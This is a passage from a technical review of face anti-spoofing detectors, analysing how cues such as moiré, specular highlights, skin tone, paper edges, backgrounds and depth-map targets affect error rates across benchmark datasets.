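| Full method | 5.95 | 7.33 | 5.45 | 10.88 | 7.40 | 0.979 |
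| Rebuilds pixels, not frequencies | 6.43 | 9.33 | 7.85 | 10.80 | 8.60 | 0.972 |
| No triplet loss | 8.33 | 9.22 | 9.45 | 12.31 | 9.83 | 0.963 |
| Colour input, rebuilds colour | 7.66 | 7.74 | 10.89 | 12.61 | 9.73 | 0.964 |
| Grey input, rebuilds grey | 11.43 | 9.33 | 15.45 | 12.95 | 12.29 | 0.933 |
| Grey input, rebuilds colour | 11.76 | 11.10 | 15.50 | 13.03 | 12.85 | 0.933 |

A mean HTER of 7.40% is far better than the near-chance results of 2013 and 2014, although those detectors were trained on only one dataset. Rebuilding frequencies instead of pixels lowers the mean error by 1.2 percentage points but barely changes it on OULU-NPU. Removing colour from the input raises the mean error by almost five points, more than any other change, and nearly triples the error on Replay-Attack. Much of what the network uses therefore seems to depend on colour. That could include coloured moiré, but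 could equally be the limited range of colours that a printer or screen can reproduce.

The method also did well within OULU-NPU, with ACERs of 0.6%, 1.5%, 0.6% and 2.5% on Protocols I to IV. Cao and Ma call the last two results state of the art. On Protocol IV, the next-best method in their comparison, PatchNet, had an ACER of 2.9%. The two methods had the same APCER, and the difference in BPCER, 2.5% against 3.3%, is one live video out of 120.

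To see which bands a network was using, Cao and Ma measured how sensitive its loss was to small changes in the input image. They took the Fourier transform of this gradient, G, and averaged its size over all the points in each band B:

S = (1/|B|) Σ ‖G(u,v)‖

They tracked S over the first 8,000 training steps for their own method and for SSDG, an earlier method designed to generalise across datasets. SSDG concentrated on the same few bands throughout, while their method covered most of the spectrum, more evenly as training continued.

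This shows that the two networks have different sensitivities, but it is weaker evidence that SSDG had learned a shortcut. A network that relied on a valid cue within a narrow range of frequencies would give the same result. The even spread is also partly a result of the method, which suppresses the bands the network relies on most. A more direct test would remove those bands from test images and measure the effect separately on familiar and new datasets.

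### Are the suppressed bands moiré?

The gradient analysis does not connect the bands to moiré or any other physical trace. In their supplement, Cao and Ma mention moiré only when they interpret a Grad-CAM heatmap. For replay attacks, the map covers the whole face, and they suggest that the network is scanning it for details such as moiré. But such a map would also be consistent with blur, altered colour or a change in skin texture.

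The optics gives some reason to doubt that the narrow bands in SSDG were moiré. SSDG was trained on three datasets filmed with different cameras, and in the worked example the same screen produces moiré at 0.154 cycles per pixel in one camera and 0.346 in another. A network that relied on moiré in all three datasets would probably need a wide range of frequencies. Resizing every face to a common size might narrow that range, so this argument is only suggestive.

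Other differences between live faces and spoofs appear in the frequency bands. Some early detectors assumed that a spoof contains less fine detail than a live face because a camera has captured the image twice. *Learnable Multi-level Frequency Decomposition and Hierarchical Attention* notes that hand-made frequency features of this kind mostly reflect the conditions of capture, such as the screen, the photo or the sensor. Moiré adds energy at certain frequencies and blur removes it. The measure S records only the size of the gradient, not its direction, so it would register a network's sensitivity to either change.

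Separate results for each attack type could settle the question. If a suppressed band carried moiré, removing it from test images should make the detector miss more replay attacks but have little effect on how many print attacks it misses. The HTERs on MCIO pool the two kinds of attack, so they cannot show this difference. Reliance on a few frequency bands is a plausible shortcut, but little evidence so far supports equating it with moiré.

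### Good evidence of a screen, no evidence of a live face

Moiré is a reliable sign of a screen when the camera is sharp and close enough, and when resizing and compression have not destroyed the pattern. Garcia and de Queiroz suggest requiring a minimum face size and camera resolution for this reason. Even then, a finely striped shirt or a window blind can also produce moiré and cause a false alarm. Cropping tightly around the face avoids most of these false alarms.

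Masks have no pixel grid, so finding no moiré does not rule them out. Many printers build up colours on paper from a regular pattern of dots, and Garcia and de Queiroz point out that these dots can also interfere with the camera's grid. But they tested only screens, and a print will leave no such trace if it has no regular dot pattern that the camera can resolve. Cai, Li and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Learning Meta Pattern for Face Anti-Spoofing* that hand-made features rest on specific physical assumptions and that few can handle diverse attacks.

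Half of the attacks in OULU-NPU are prints and half are replays. Suppose a detector catches every replay by its moiré, misses every print and never rejects a live face. Its HTER is 25% because it accepts half of all attacks, but its ACER is 50% because that metric uses the error rate for the worst-detected attack type, which here is prints. Later methods that train networks to predict moiré maps, or that add synthetic moiré to the training data, may detect screens better, but they still need other cues for paper and masks.

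A detector that relied only on moiré would accept attacks that lacked the pattern but would seldom reject live faces, so its HTER could hardly rise above 50%. Missing moiré therefore cannot explain why LBP-TOP's HTER reached 61.33% on CASIA-FASD.

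## Specular reflections from paper, glass and skin

A detector that relies on reflections may accept an attack that doesn't produce them. It may also reject a live person, because foreheads, eyes and spectacles reflect a lamp just as paper and glass do.

### Diffuse and specular light

A surface reflects light in two ways. In diffuse reflection, light enters the material, scatters among the pigments and comes out in all directions, having taken on the colour of the surface. In specular reflection, light bounces off the outermost layer and keeps the colour of the lamp. It leaves mostly in one direction, as from a mirror, so it forms a bright spot whose position depends on the positions of the lamp and the viewer.

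The Phong model, a standard formula in computer graphics, adds these two parts to the ambient light that arrives from the whole room. For one point and one colour channel, the brightness is

I = k_a·A + k_d·L·cos θ + k_s·L·(cos α)ⁿ

A is the ambient light and L is the lamp's light. The angle θ is how far the surface is turned away from the lamp, and α is the angle between the direction to the camera and the direction in which a mirror would reflect the lamp's light. The coefficients k_a and k_d differ between red, green and blue because they depend on the surface's colour, while k_s is about the same for all three. The exponent n is larger for smoother surfaces. A highlight falls to half its brightness 21° from the mirror direction at n = 10, and within 5° at n = 200.

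The pigments melanin and haemoglobin colour the skin's diffuse reflection. According to *Improving Shadow Suppression for Illumination Robust Face Recognition* (2017), variation in these pigments simply scales that reflection up or down, while highlights have the same spectrum as the lamp and cover only a small part of the face. The surface of a face points in many directions, so some spot on the nose or forehead is usually angled to reflect the lamp directly into the camera.

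A glossy print is flat or nearly flat. Its ink reflects light diffusely, while its smooth coating produces a specular reflection that may appear as one large patch or miss the camera altogether. Matte paper spreads the lamp's light so widely that the picture only looks paler. A screen makes its picture with its own light, and its cover glass adds reflections of the lamp and the room. Prints and screens also reproduce the highlights captured in the original photograph of the face, which stay in the same place in the picture wherever the new lamp stands.

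*Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026) argues that specular reflection is the hardest part of a face image to fake, but it deals with digital forgeries, in which software has to generate the highlights. In a presentation attack, a real lamp shines on real paper or glass and adds a highlight that is physically correct for that object. Detecting that the highlight is wrong for a face would require the shape of the face and the direction of the light. *Reflection Analysis for Face Morphing Attack Detection* (2018) calculates where the highlights in a passport photo belong, but it needs a 3D model of the person's face and an estimate of the lamps' positions, neither of which is available to a phone that takes one ordinary picture.

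### The detector of Wen, Han and Jain

*Face Spoof Detection With Image Distortion Analysis* (Wen, Han and Jain, 2015) uses four hand-designed features: specular reflection, blurriness, chromatic moments and colour diversity. Chromatic moments summarise how the colours are distributed. Colour diversity is included because a printer or screen reproduces fewer colours than a camera records from a live face. The method combines the outputs of several classifiers trained on different kinds of attack and, for a video, takes a vote over many frames.

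They also collected MSU-MFSD for the study, filming each person live about once with each of its two cameras. Yu and colleagues describe the setting only as indoors, but list five lighting conditions for ROSE-Youtu. A classifier trained on MSU-MFSD therefore has little chance to learn how the same face looks under different lighting.

According to MSU, Jain credited the method's robustness to its use of four different features. That helps only if the features fail separately, and a change of lamp affects at least three of them. It moves the highlights, shifts the colour balance and, if the new lamp is dim, leaves fewer distinct colours in the picture. Blur, the fourth feature, may also increase, because cameras often use a longer exposure in poor light. Since the classifiers used all four features together, we can't tell from their error rate how much reflections contributed.

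### How a detector learns the lamp

Suppose a research team films its attacks at one desk, with the camera facing the centre of a glossy photo 150 mm wide and a lamp 100 mm to one side of the camera. The photo reflects light like a flat mirror, at the same angle at which it arrives, so the highlight appears halfway between the camera and the lamp, 50 mm from the centre of the photo. Every print in the dataset then has a white patch on the same cheek, while the live faces filmed at that desk have only small bright spots on the nose and forehead.

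The rule "a white patch on that cheek means a spoof" correctly classifies every video in this dataset, including the held-out ones. It is also easy to learn, and once the detector has learned it, little error remains to train it on fainter differences, an effect called gradient starvation.

A second team places its lamp 200 mm from the camera. The highlight would fall 100 mm from the centre, but the photo ends at 75 mm, so the camera records no highlight and the detector accepts the print. In the same room, someone with oily skin or large spectacles may have a white patch in the area the detector checks, which makes it reject that person. Together, these two kinds of error can push the detector's HTER above 50%.

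The cue is thus only partly a trace of the attack, because the smooth, flat surface belongs to the spoof but the position and size of the reflected patch also depend on the desk setup.

A person's surroundings can greatly change the specular light on their face. *PARAPH* (2016) uses polarising filters to tell specular light from diffuse light. In one recording of a live person, one side of the face showed bright specular light, while the other showed almost none because the wall on that side was not shiny. The live face still looked clearly different from the spoofs, but an ordinary camera records only the sum of the two kinds of light, so it can't compare them.

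### Error rates under new lighting

*On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fisher Vector based Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) reports that its detector's false alarms on SiW-M, a dataset with many kinds of attack, mostly involved live faces in uneven light. The detector classified them as prints or replays, which have similar irregular bright patches. This mistake is expected, but examining only the failures doesn't show how much higher the error rate is in uneven light than in even light.

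OULU-NPU tests detectors on new lighting and backgrounds in Protocol I and on new spoof materials in Protocol II, so the two effects can be compared. The percentages below come from *DRL-FAS* (2020). GRADIANT was an entry in the 2017 competition on this dataset, and Auxiliary is the network trained on depth maps and pulse signals.

| Method | APCER, new lighting and background | BPCER, new lighting and background | APCER, new printer and display | BPCER, new printer and display |
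|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIANT | 1.3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| MSR-ResNet | 5.1 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| DRL-FAS | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| DeSpoofing | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Auxiliary | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

GRADIANT rejected 15 of the 120 live videos (12.5%) from the new session and accepted very few attacks. MSR-ResNet and DRL-FAS also rejected more live faces on Protocol I than on Protocol II. DeSpoofing and Auxiliary did not, so the new session's videos must have contained enough evidence for a detector to recognise most live faces.

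These figures don't establish that highlights caused the errors, because new lighting also changes the exposure, colours and shadows, and the background changed at the same time. A shift in GRADIANT's scores past its fixed threshold would also produce a high BPCER and a low APCER.

### Skin tone

Darker skin reflects 30% to 50% less light than lighter skin under standard lighting, according to figures cited by Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*. In the Phong model, pigment weakens the diffuse reflection but not the highlight. If the diffuse reflection has a brightness of 100 and a highlight adds 40, the highlighted spot is 1.4 times as bright as the skin around it. If the diffuse reflection is 40% weaker, the same highlight makes the spot 1.67 times as bright. A detector that treats strong highlights as signs of a spoof should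 therefore reject more live people with dark skin.

Abduh and Ivrissimtzis (2022) report results that don't follow that pattern in *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing*. They trained a network to reproduce images of live faces, and classified a new face as an attack if the network reproduced it badly. The table gives HTERs on SiW in per cent, using their names for the groups.

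| Trained on | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack | 13.5 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 19.2 |
| SiW | 11.5 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

African faces had the lowest error in both rows, although they made up only 2% of the people in Replay-Attack and 7% in SiW. But 7% of SiW is about 12 people, too few to represent a population. The method may also favour dark images because it measures squared differences in brightness. If every pixel is 40% darker, the same relative mistake produces only 36% of the squared error.

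The threshold matters too. The network reproduced a few live African faces very badly, especially when trained on Replay-Attack. It still rejected these faces at thresholds high enough to accept nearly every other live face, so Abduh and Ivrissimtzis found threshold ranges in which African people fared worse than each of the other groups.

Ntung and colleagues used CeFA, a dataset with about 500 people from each of three ethnic groups. They trained on African and East Asian faces and held out Central Asian faces for testing. ResNet18, a convolutional network, rejected 0.38% of live African faces, 0.18% of East Asian faces and 10.44% of Central Asian faces. DeiT-S, a vision transformer that compares patches from across the whole image, rejected 0.73%, 0.47% and 2.89%, respectively.

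They suggest that ResNet18 had learned local skin textures that did not carry over to a new group. Judging by their other figures, the threshold was at least partly responsible. ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.9987 and an EER of 1.89% on the same test, so its scores still separated live faces from attacks very well. With a threshold suited to the new group, most of the wrongly rejected people would have passed.

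The results also don't show that DeiT-S is fairer to the groups in its training data. Its ACER differed by 0.13 percentage points between African and East Asian faces, compared with 0.10 for ResNet18. Ntung and colleagues describe 0.13 as an 83% reduction from the remaining gap of 0.75 in *Fairness-Aware Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Local Binary Patterns*, by Ndibwile, Landon and Tuyisenge, but the older figure is a gap in accuracy, not ACER. According to the method section, the team also brightened African faces more than the others before giving them to any network, so the experiment can't show how the networks would treat unadjusted pictures of dark skin. It also didn't measure highlights.

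### Spectacles

Ebihara, Sakurai and Imaoka (2019), in *Specular- and Diffuse-reflection-based Face Spoofing Detection for Mobile Devices*, built a detector that looks for the reflection of a phone's flash in the eyes. They warn that glasses also reflect the flash, which hides the iris's reflection and causes more errors.

In *Fairness in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), Fang, Yang and colleagues combined six datasets and hand-labelled features such as spectacles, beards and make-up. Every detector they tested protected people less well when something such as spectacles or a beard covered part of the face. Beards don't reflect a lamp as lenses do, so the covering itself may matter more than the glare. No published error rate seems to separate the effect of covering from that of glare.

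Fang and colleagues report that in CelebA-Spoof, a dataset of more than 10,000 people, everyone labelled as wearing spectacles is live. If these labels are complete, a network could also learn the opposite shortcut, that spectacles mean a live face. But the labels are probably incomplete, because the attacks are likely to include copies of people who wear spectacles.

### A lamp that the phone controls

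A flash lights the face from a known direction. Ebihara and colleagues use the whole phone screen as a flash for about 200 milliseconds and take one picture with it and one without. A live eye is curved and shiny, so a white spot appears only in the picture taken with the flash. Because the spot moves with the angle of the head, the method sorts the brightness changes within each iris by size and ignores where they occurred.

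For the rest of the face, the method uses diffuse light. At each point it divides the difference between the two pictures by their sum:

S = (I_flash − I_room) / (I_flash + I_room)

If a surface reflects a fraction K of the light, then I_room = K·B and I_flash = K·(F·cos θ + B), where B is the room light and F is the flash. K cancels out:

S = F·cos θ / (F·cos θ + 2B)

The result depends on the angle of the surface, and therefore on the relief of the face, but not on skin colour. It still depends on the room light. *Enhancing Mobile Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Lin and Yan, 2023) only subtracts one flash picture from another, which removes the room light but leaves K in the result. The table applies both calculations to invented values, with F·cos θ = 80.

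| Skin reflects | Room light | Without flash | With flash | Difference | Difference divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 72 | 48 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 36 | 24 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 120 | 72 | 120 | 48 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 120 | 36 | 60 | 24 | 0.25 |

The difference stays the same when the room lighting changes but halves for the darker skin, while the ratio is the same for both skins but halves in the brighter room. A detector therefore still needs training data with varied skin tones if it uses the difference, or varied room lighting if it uses the ratio. Ebihara and colleagues recorded 20 people in a bright office and a dark corridor, with and without spectacles. They left out masks, which are themselves three-dimensional.

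## Paper edges, screen frames and backgrounds

A printed photo has an edge, a tablet has a frame, and someone or something has to hold them up. Hadid (2014), in *Face Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks*, points out that a good fake can be nearly impossible to recognise from the face alone, but that anyone can see at once that a person is holding a photo or a display in front of the camera.

### Detecting the paper or the screen

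Komulainen, Hadid and Pietikäinen (2013), in *Context based face anti-spoofing*, tried to give a detector the same ability. They describe their work as the first published attempt to find the spoof medium (the paper or screen) in the scene around the face. They argued that no single technique would catch every attack, and that researchers should build a separate detector for each kind of attack and combine them.

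*An Overview of Face Liveness Detection* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) describes the method as a cascade of two detectors. One finds the upper body and checks whether the head and shoulders line up, which they seldom do when someone holds up a picture of a face. The other, trained on real attacks, looks for the medium displaying the face. Both use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which measure how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within small cells. The straight border of a sheet of paper produces high values in one direction along a row of cells.

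Chakraborty and Das report an error of 3.3% to 6.8% for the method on CASIA-FASD. The dataset suits the method well because the real room stays visible around the spoof. Komulainen, Hadid and Pietikäinen also tested the method across datasets and called its ability to generalise promising.

### Attacks with no visible edge

An earlier paper from the same group, *Complementary Countermeasures for Detecting Scenic Face Spoofing Attacks* (Komulainen, Hadid and colleagues, 2013), describes where this approach stops working. It distinguishes close-up attacks from scenic ones. A close-up attack shows only a face, so the camera usually also records the edge of the medium or the attacker's hands. A scenic attack shows the face with a background, and the copied scene fills the picture. The attacks in Replay-Attack are scenic, so there are no medium edges in view for an edge detector to find.

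For these attacks, Komulainen and colleagues combined the face-and-background motion cue described earlier with LBP texture within the face. On Replay-Attack, the HTER was 11.2% for the motion detector, 15.1% for the texture detector and 5.1% for the combination. Each detector misclassified about 12% of the short test clips, but the two failed together on only 1.37%. If their errors were unrelated, they would fail together on about 1.5%, so the cues seem close to independent.

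The motion cue needs the background as much as an edge detector does. A tight face crop removes both.

Worn masks and faces on clothing have no frame either. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) addresses attacks in which someone wears a picture of a face on a T-shirt. Its method runs a face detector and a person detector on the whole image and checks whether their boxes fit together, much as the 2013 method checked the head against the shoulders. It can also treat a second face or person in the image as a warning. This check is reasonable at an automated border gate, which admits one person at a time, but it would cause many false alarms on a phone in a crowded room.

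### How much of the picture to keep

Most detectors nevertheless receive only a tight crop of the face. *Myope Models* (Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2021) mentions two practical reasons. Cropping lets a system handle several faces in one frame, and early detectors had to work with recognition systems that already used the face region. A crop also removes rooms, stands and other things that might accidentally reveal the label.

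Recent papers differ on whether a detector should use the area around the face. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026), which uses a multimodal language model as the detector, tells the model to ignore everything outside the face, and to ignore black borders because the input images are already cropped and aligned. Cropping and aligning an image can thus create a border that resembles a screen frame. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a benchmark for faces 1 to 100 metres away, instead makes each face box 40% wider and taller. It sorts images into live faces, live faces with props and spoofs, so its detectors need to see the props.

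Even a small margin around the face can improve accuracy. *A Dataset and Benchmark Towards Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing Under Surveillance Scenarios* (2021) trained the same network on crops of several sizes, using a dataset with both flat and three-dimensional spoofs. Boxes 1.3 times the detected size gave the best accuracy, 1.21% higher than unexpanded boxes. But face detectors often leave out the forehead, so some of the gain may have come from including more of the face.

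Yang and colleagues' 2014 crop experiment covers a wider range. Its cross-dataset results, in which the tightest crop did worst, appear earlier in the discussion of CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack. The table adds the results within each dataset and after training on both together. The figures are HTERs in per cent, averaged over versions of the network that received one, two and three frames.

| Width of the crop, relative to the face box | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
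|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on CASIA-FASD | 7.63 | 5.41 | 5.08 | 5.66 | 7.49 |
| Trained and tested on Replay-Attack | 2.30 | 3.19 | 2.93 | 2.53 | 2.43 |
| Trained on both, tested on CASIA-FASD | 12.74 | 7.96 | 5.75 | 6.48 | 7.69 |
| Trained on both, tested on Replay-Attack | 3.58 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Width of the face box in the input, in pixels | 128 | 91 | 71 | 58 | 49 |

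On CASIA-FASD, the middle crop size worked best. Yang and colleagues explain that a moderately wide crop includes the edge of the photo, while a very wide one mostly shows the real room, which looks the same in live and spoof videos. Replay-Attack has no such edges, but a wide crop shows more of the copied background, with its blur and odd reflections. They concluded that anti-spoofing should classify the region in which a fake face appears, not only the face.

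Yang and colleagues resized every crop to 128 by 128 pixels, so a wider crop also gave the network a smaller, less detailed face, as shown in the last row of the table, which is calculated from the crop ratios. Fine texture depends heavily on the camera, so losing some of it could have helped the network transfer to another dataset even if the background had contributed nothing.

### One network, with and without background

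Neto and colleagues compared full pictures with face crops more directly, preparing both versions of each frame from ROSE-Youtu, NUAA and Replay-Attack. They used MobileNet v2, a compact convolutional network pretrained to classify everyday photographs, with inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. In ROSE-Youtu, they trained on ten people and tested on the other ten.

They trained the network in several ways. The binary version learned only "live" or "spoof". The multi-task version had a second output that also had to name the attack, with one class for live faces and one for each of the dataset's seven attacks. Its loss is the sum of two terms:

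L = L_binary + L_type

L_type is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class out of eight. A single cue that separates all spoofs from live faces brings the first term close to zero, but the second stays high until the network can also distinguish a paper mask from a laptop screen. The extra task may therefore counter gradient starvation. At test time, only the live-or-spoof output matters.

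Each of these versions also had an adversarial variant meant to discard irrelevant information. The table gives EERs in per cent for networks trained on ROSE-Youtu.

| Training | Background | ROSE-Youtu | NUAA | Replay-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | no | 1.32 | 22.04 | 29.43 |
| Binary | yes | 0.73 | 13.45 | 12.29 |
| Multi-task | no | 1.26 | 23.61 | 26.13 |
| Multi-task | yes | 0.24 | 3.89 | 13.91 |
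| Adversarial binary | no | 1.76 | 28.31 | 26.03 |
| Adversarial binary | yes | 0.76 | 18.11 | 17.12 |
| Adversarial multi-task | no | 1.91 | 35.66 | 26.15 |
| Adversarial multi-task | yes | 0.60 | 23.85 | 19.46 |

On ROSE-Youtu, including the background lowered the multi-task network's EER from 1.26% to 0.24%. At a threshold of 0.5, the network accepted 0.15% of attacks instead of 1.34%, and rejected 0.40% of live faces instead of 1.17%. DRL-FAS, the best earlier method that Neto and colleagues list, had an EER of 1.8%. The background accounts for only part of the improvement over DRL-FAS, because the cropped version had already reached 1.26%.

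In separate tests within the other two datasets, including the background lowered the binary network's EER on NUAA from 2.91% to zero. On Replay-Attack, the EER was zero with or without it. We can't tell from these intra-dataset gains whether the background supplied a real trace of spoofing or an accidental cue, because either would lower the error.

In the more informative cross-dataset columns, adding the background lowered the EER in all eight comparisons. For the binary network, it dropped from 22.04% to 13.45% on NUAA and from 29.43% to 12.29% on Replay-Attack. Because these are EERs, a shift in the scores can't explain the difference, so the background must have helped the network to rank spoofs above live faces. This goes against the simple account in which a network learns its training dataset's backgrounds and then fails elsewhere. If the background had supplied only features specific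 to ROSE-Youtu, such as its rooms, adding it should have left the results on other datasets unchanged or made them worse.

The errors on the new datasets were still high. With background included, the binary network's EER was about 17 times as high on Replay-Attack as on ROSE-Youtu, and about 18 times as high on NUAA. Perhaps only some of the cues it learned carried over.

The large gain on Replay-Attack can't come from paper edges or screen frames, the most obvious cues that could have carried over, because its attacks show no edges. It could come from blur or reflections across the copied background, as Yang and colleagues suggested for their own network. The size of the face is again a possible cause. A face that fills a third of the frame's width is about 75 pixels wide after resizing, compared with 224 pixels in a tight crop. Researchers could separate the effects of background and face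 size by shrinking the cropped faces to their size in the full pictures and repeating the test.

Neither NUAA nor Replay-Attack contains masks, so the improvement on them is no evidence that a background helps against masks in a new dataset.

### Leaving one attack out

Neto and colleagues also tested the multi-task network on each attack in ROSE-Youtu after leaving that attack out of training. For comparison, they trained and tested it on each attack alone. They ran both tests on pictures with background. All figures are percentages.

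| Attack | EER, the only attack in training | EER, left out of training | APCER, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still print | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Moving print | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Lenovo screen | 0.11 | 3.27 | 3.09 |
| Mac screen | 0.71 | 7.57 | 13.82 |
| Paper mask with eye and mouth openings | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Paper mask without openings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Paper mask with the upper part cut | 0.00 | 1.77 | 0.35 |

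The Mac screen had the highest EER, at 7.57%, compared with 3.27% or less for the other six attacks. Neto and colleagues attribute this to its high resolution. It was also the hardest attack to detect when the network had trained on it, which supports their explanation.

The test is mild, though. When the Mac screen was left out of training, the Lenovo screen remained, and when one type of paper mask was left out, two others remained. The phones and lighting conditions also stayed the same. The low error rates show that the network could detect an attack similar to those it had trained on, but without the same test on cropped faces, it is unclear how much the background contributed.

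### Why adversarial training didn't help

Neto and colleagues expected some background information to be useful and the rest to be a nuisance, and they designed their adversarial variant to separate the two. It splits the network's internal description of a picture into two lists of numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the classifier uses only e₁. A decoder tries to rebuild the picture from e₂ and a copy of e₁ with added noise, which encourages the network to store the picture's general content in e₂. Further terms in the loss make it hard to predict either list from the other, so that they don't hold the same information.

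This made the EER worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table. The exception was the binary network on cropped faces from Replay-Attack, where the EER fell from 29.43% to 26.03%. The largest increase, from 3.89% to 23.85%, was for the multi-task network on NUAA with background. Neto and colleagues suggest that the lack of a large anti-spoofing dataset held the method back.

Another possible explanation is the design, which gives the network no information about which features are accidental. The classifier's loss falls when e₁ keeps whatever predicts the label, and an accidental cue predicts the label very well in the training data. The method can discard a wall that looks the same behind live faces and spoofs, but nothing in the training favors discarding an object that appears only with spoofs.

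Another variant, dynamic frame selection, also failed to help. It scored every frame of a test video and kept the one most likely to be an attack, so a single suspicious frame was enough to reject a live person. With background, the multi-task network's BPCER rose from 0.40% to 2.23%.

### The pin in the heatmap

Neto and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, to one replay, one paper mask and one print of the same person to see which parts of each picture the networks used. The network with background produced a heatmap of the replay that highlighted reflections. The network without background classified the replay as live, and its heatmap showed no clear cue. For the paper mask, both heatmaps highlighted the mask itself.

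For the print, the heatmap of the network given the background was concentrated on a pin that held up the photo. Neto and colleagues call the pin an important background artefact. They treat the heatmap as a reason to keep the background, because a human inspector would also look at the pin.

A real face doesn't normally have a pin above it, so a guard who saw one would be right to suspect a photo. The guard would understand that the pin was holding up a sheet of paper, and would be equally suspicious of tape, a clip or a hand. But a network trained on labelled pictures may have learned only that a small object in a certain place goes with the label "spoof".

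The pin is also an accidental cue. It is in the picture because the people who made the dataset chose to mount a photo that way, and it isn't a property of printed paper or of a living face. Even if its heatmap looked sensible, a network that depended on the pin would miss the same attack when another team held its prints by hand, and it could mistake a live person in front of a noticeboard for an attack.

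The leave-one-out results suggest that this network could detect still prints without relying on the pin. Still prints are probably the only attack in ROSE-Youtu that needed a pin, so the network had no pins to learn from when Neto and colleagues left these prints out of training. Yet its EER on still prints was only 0.95%. The network may still have relied on the pin when the training data included pins, and a heatmap can't show whether it did.

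### What a crop removes

The surroundings of a face contain very different kinds of evidence, and a tight crop removes all of them together.

| Cue outside the face | Why it accompanies a spoof | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paper edge or screen frame | The medium ends within the picture | Scenic attacks, worn masks, live people near door or picture frames |
| Head and shoulders out of line | The medium covers part of a real body | Copies that include the shoulders, worn masks |
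| Background that moves with the face | The medium shows both | Close-up attacks, spoofs on a fixed stand |
| Pin or stand | The team mounted the spoof that way | Any other way of holding it |
| Room or wall | The team filmed attacks there | Any other place |

Only the pin, the stand and the room are strictly accidental. The edge, the misplaced shoulders and the shared movement are attack traces because they result from the presence of the medium, although each appears in only some attacks. *Learning Multiple Explainable and Generalizable Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (2022) calls the boundary of the medium a strong generalizable cue and trains a network to map it.

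Cropping therefore has a drawback, and it doesn't remove shortcuts within the face, such as camera blur. It is most justified when the training data are so uniform that a model can predict the label from a room or a stand.

Relying on a trace such as an edge does the most harm when the trace is missing. In the invented training set used earlier to explain gradient starvation, an edge appears in 98% of spoofs and 2% of live images. Seeing an edge there multiplies the odds of a spoof by 98/2 = 49, and seeing none divides them by 49. In a new dataset of scenic attacks, where no spoof shows an edge, its absence is almost no evidence. But a network trained on the first set will still divide the odds by 49. If the texture of the face points to a spoof at odds of 20 to 1, the network computes odds of 20/49, or about 0.4 to 1, and accepts the attack.

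A system can avoid this by using an edge only as evidence of a spoof and never treating its absence as evidence of a live face. It rejects the picture if an edge surrounds the face, and otherwise leaves the decision to a detector that sees only the face. The system will wrongly reject some live faces. In the invented example, it would reject at least the 2% of live images that show an edge, though checking that the edge encloses the face should lower that figure.

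Separate detectors for the scene and the face make such a rule possible. *Discriminative Representation Combinations for Accurate Face Spoofing Detection* (2018) combined an object detector, which used the context around the face, with a hand-designed description of fine facial texture, and found that the two complemented each other. A single network trained on whole pictures with only live/spoof labels doesn't separate the scene from the face. If most of its training spoofs show an edge, it will learn to treat a missing edge as evidence that the face is live.

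## Replacing the live/spoof label with depth and cue maps

In 2018, Liu and colleagues tried to stop networks from learning arbitrary cues, such as a screen's bezel, by changing what they have to predict. They also objected that a network trained only on live/spoof labels gives no reason for its decision. Their network predicts a depth map of the face and a pulse signal. The correct outputs are a face-shaped map and a heartbeat for a live person, and zero for both for a spoof.

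### How the targets are made

A program makes the depth map of a live face from an ordinary picture, without a depth camera, by fitting a general 3D model of the human face to it. The program adjusts 199 numbers for the shape of the face and 29 for the expression. It then scales the depths so that the point nearest the camera, usually the tip of the nose, is 1 and the farthest point is 0, and draws the result on a 32 by 32 grid. For spoofs, Liu and colleagues set every cell to zero, because all points on a sheet of paper or a screen are at about the same depth.

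If D is the target map for an image and D̂ is the network's prediction, the depth loss is

L_depth = Σ ‖D̂ − D‖₁²

The bars denote the sum of the absolute errors in all 1,024 cells. The formula squares this sum for each training image and adds the squares.

For the pulse target, the team measured each person's pulse signal on the forehead in one video with a steady pose and lighting, and converted it into 50 numbers that give the strength of each frequency. All live videos of that person share this target, while spoofs get 50 zeros. A recurrent network, which processes frames in sequence, learns to predict the signal f̂. The final score adds the sizes of the two predictions, and a high score means a live face:

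score = ‖f̂‖² + 0.015 ‖D̂‖²

The pulse part of the score depends on the depth part. Before a frame reaches the recurrent network that estimates the pulse, a registration layer aligns the face with the other frames and removes features wherever the predicted depth is below 0.1. If the depth map is nearly empty, the recurrent network receives almost no features and will also tend to predict zero.

The network also probably does not measure a pulse. Limited memory restricted it to five consecutive frames at a time, which last about 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. A heart beating 60 times a minute takes one second per beat. The network more likely recognises live skin in some other way and then produces a typical pulse spectrum.

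### The comparison with binary supervision

To test the new targets, Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the network on 20 people from SiW and tested them on Protocol I of OULU-NPU. The table gives the percentage of true detections at four rates of false detections.

| Version | 1% false | 2% false | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live/spoof label only | 8.5 | 18.1 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
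| Depth | 40.2 | 46.9 | 78.5 | 93.5 |
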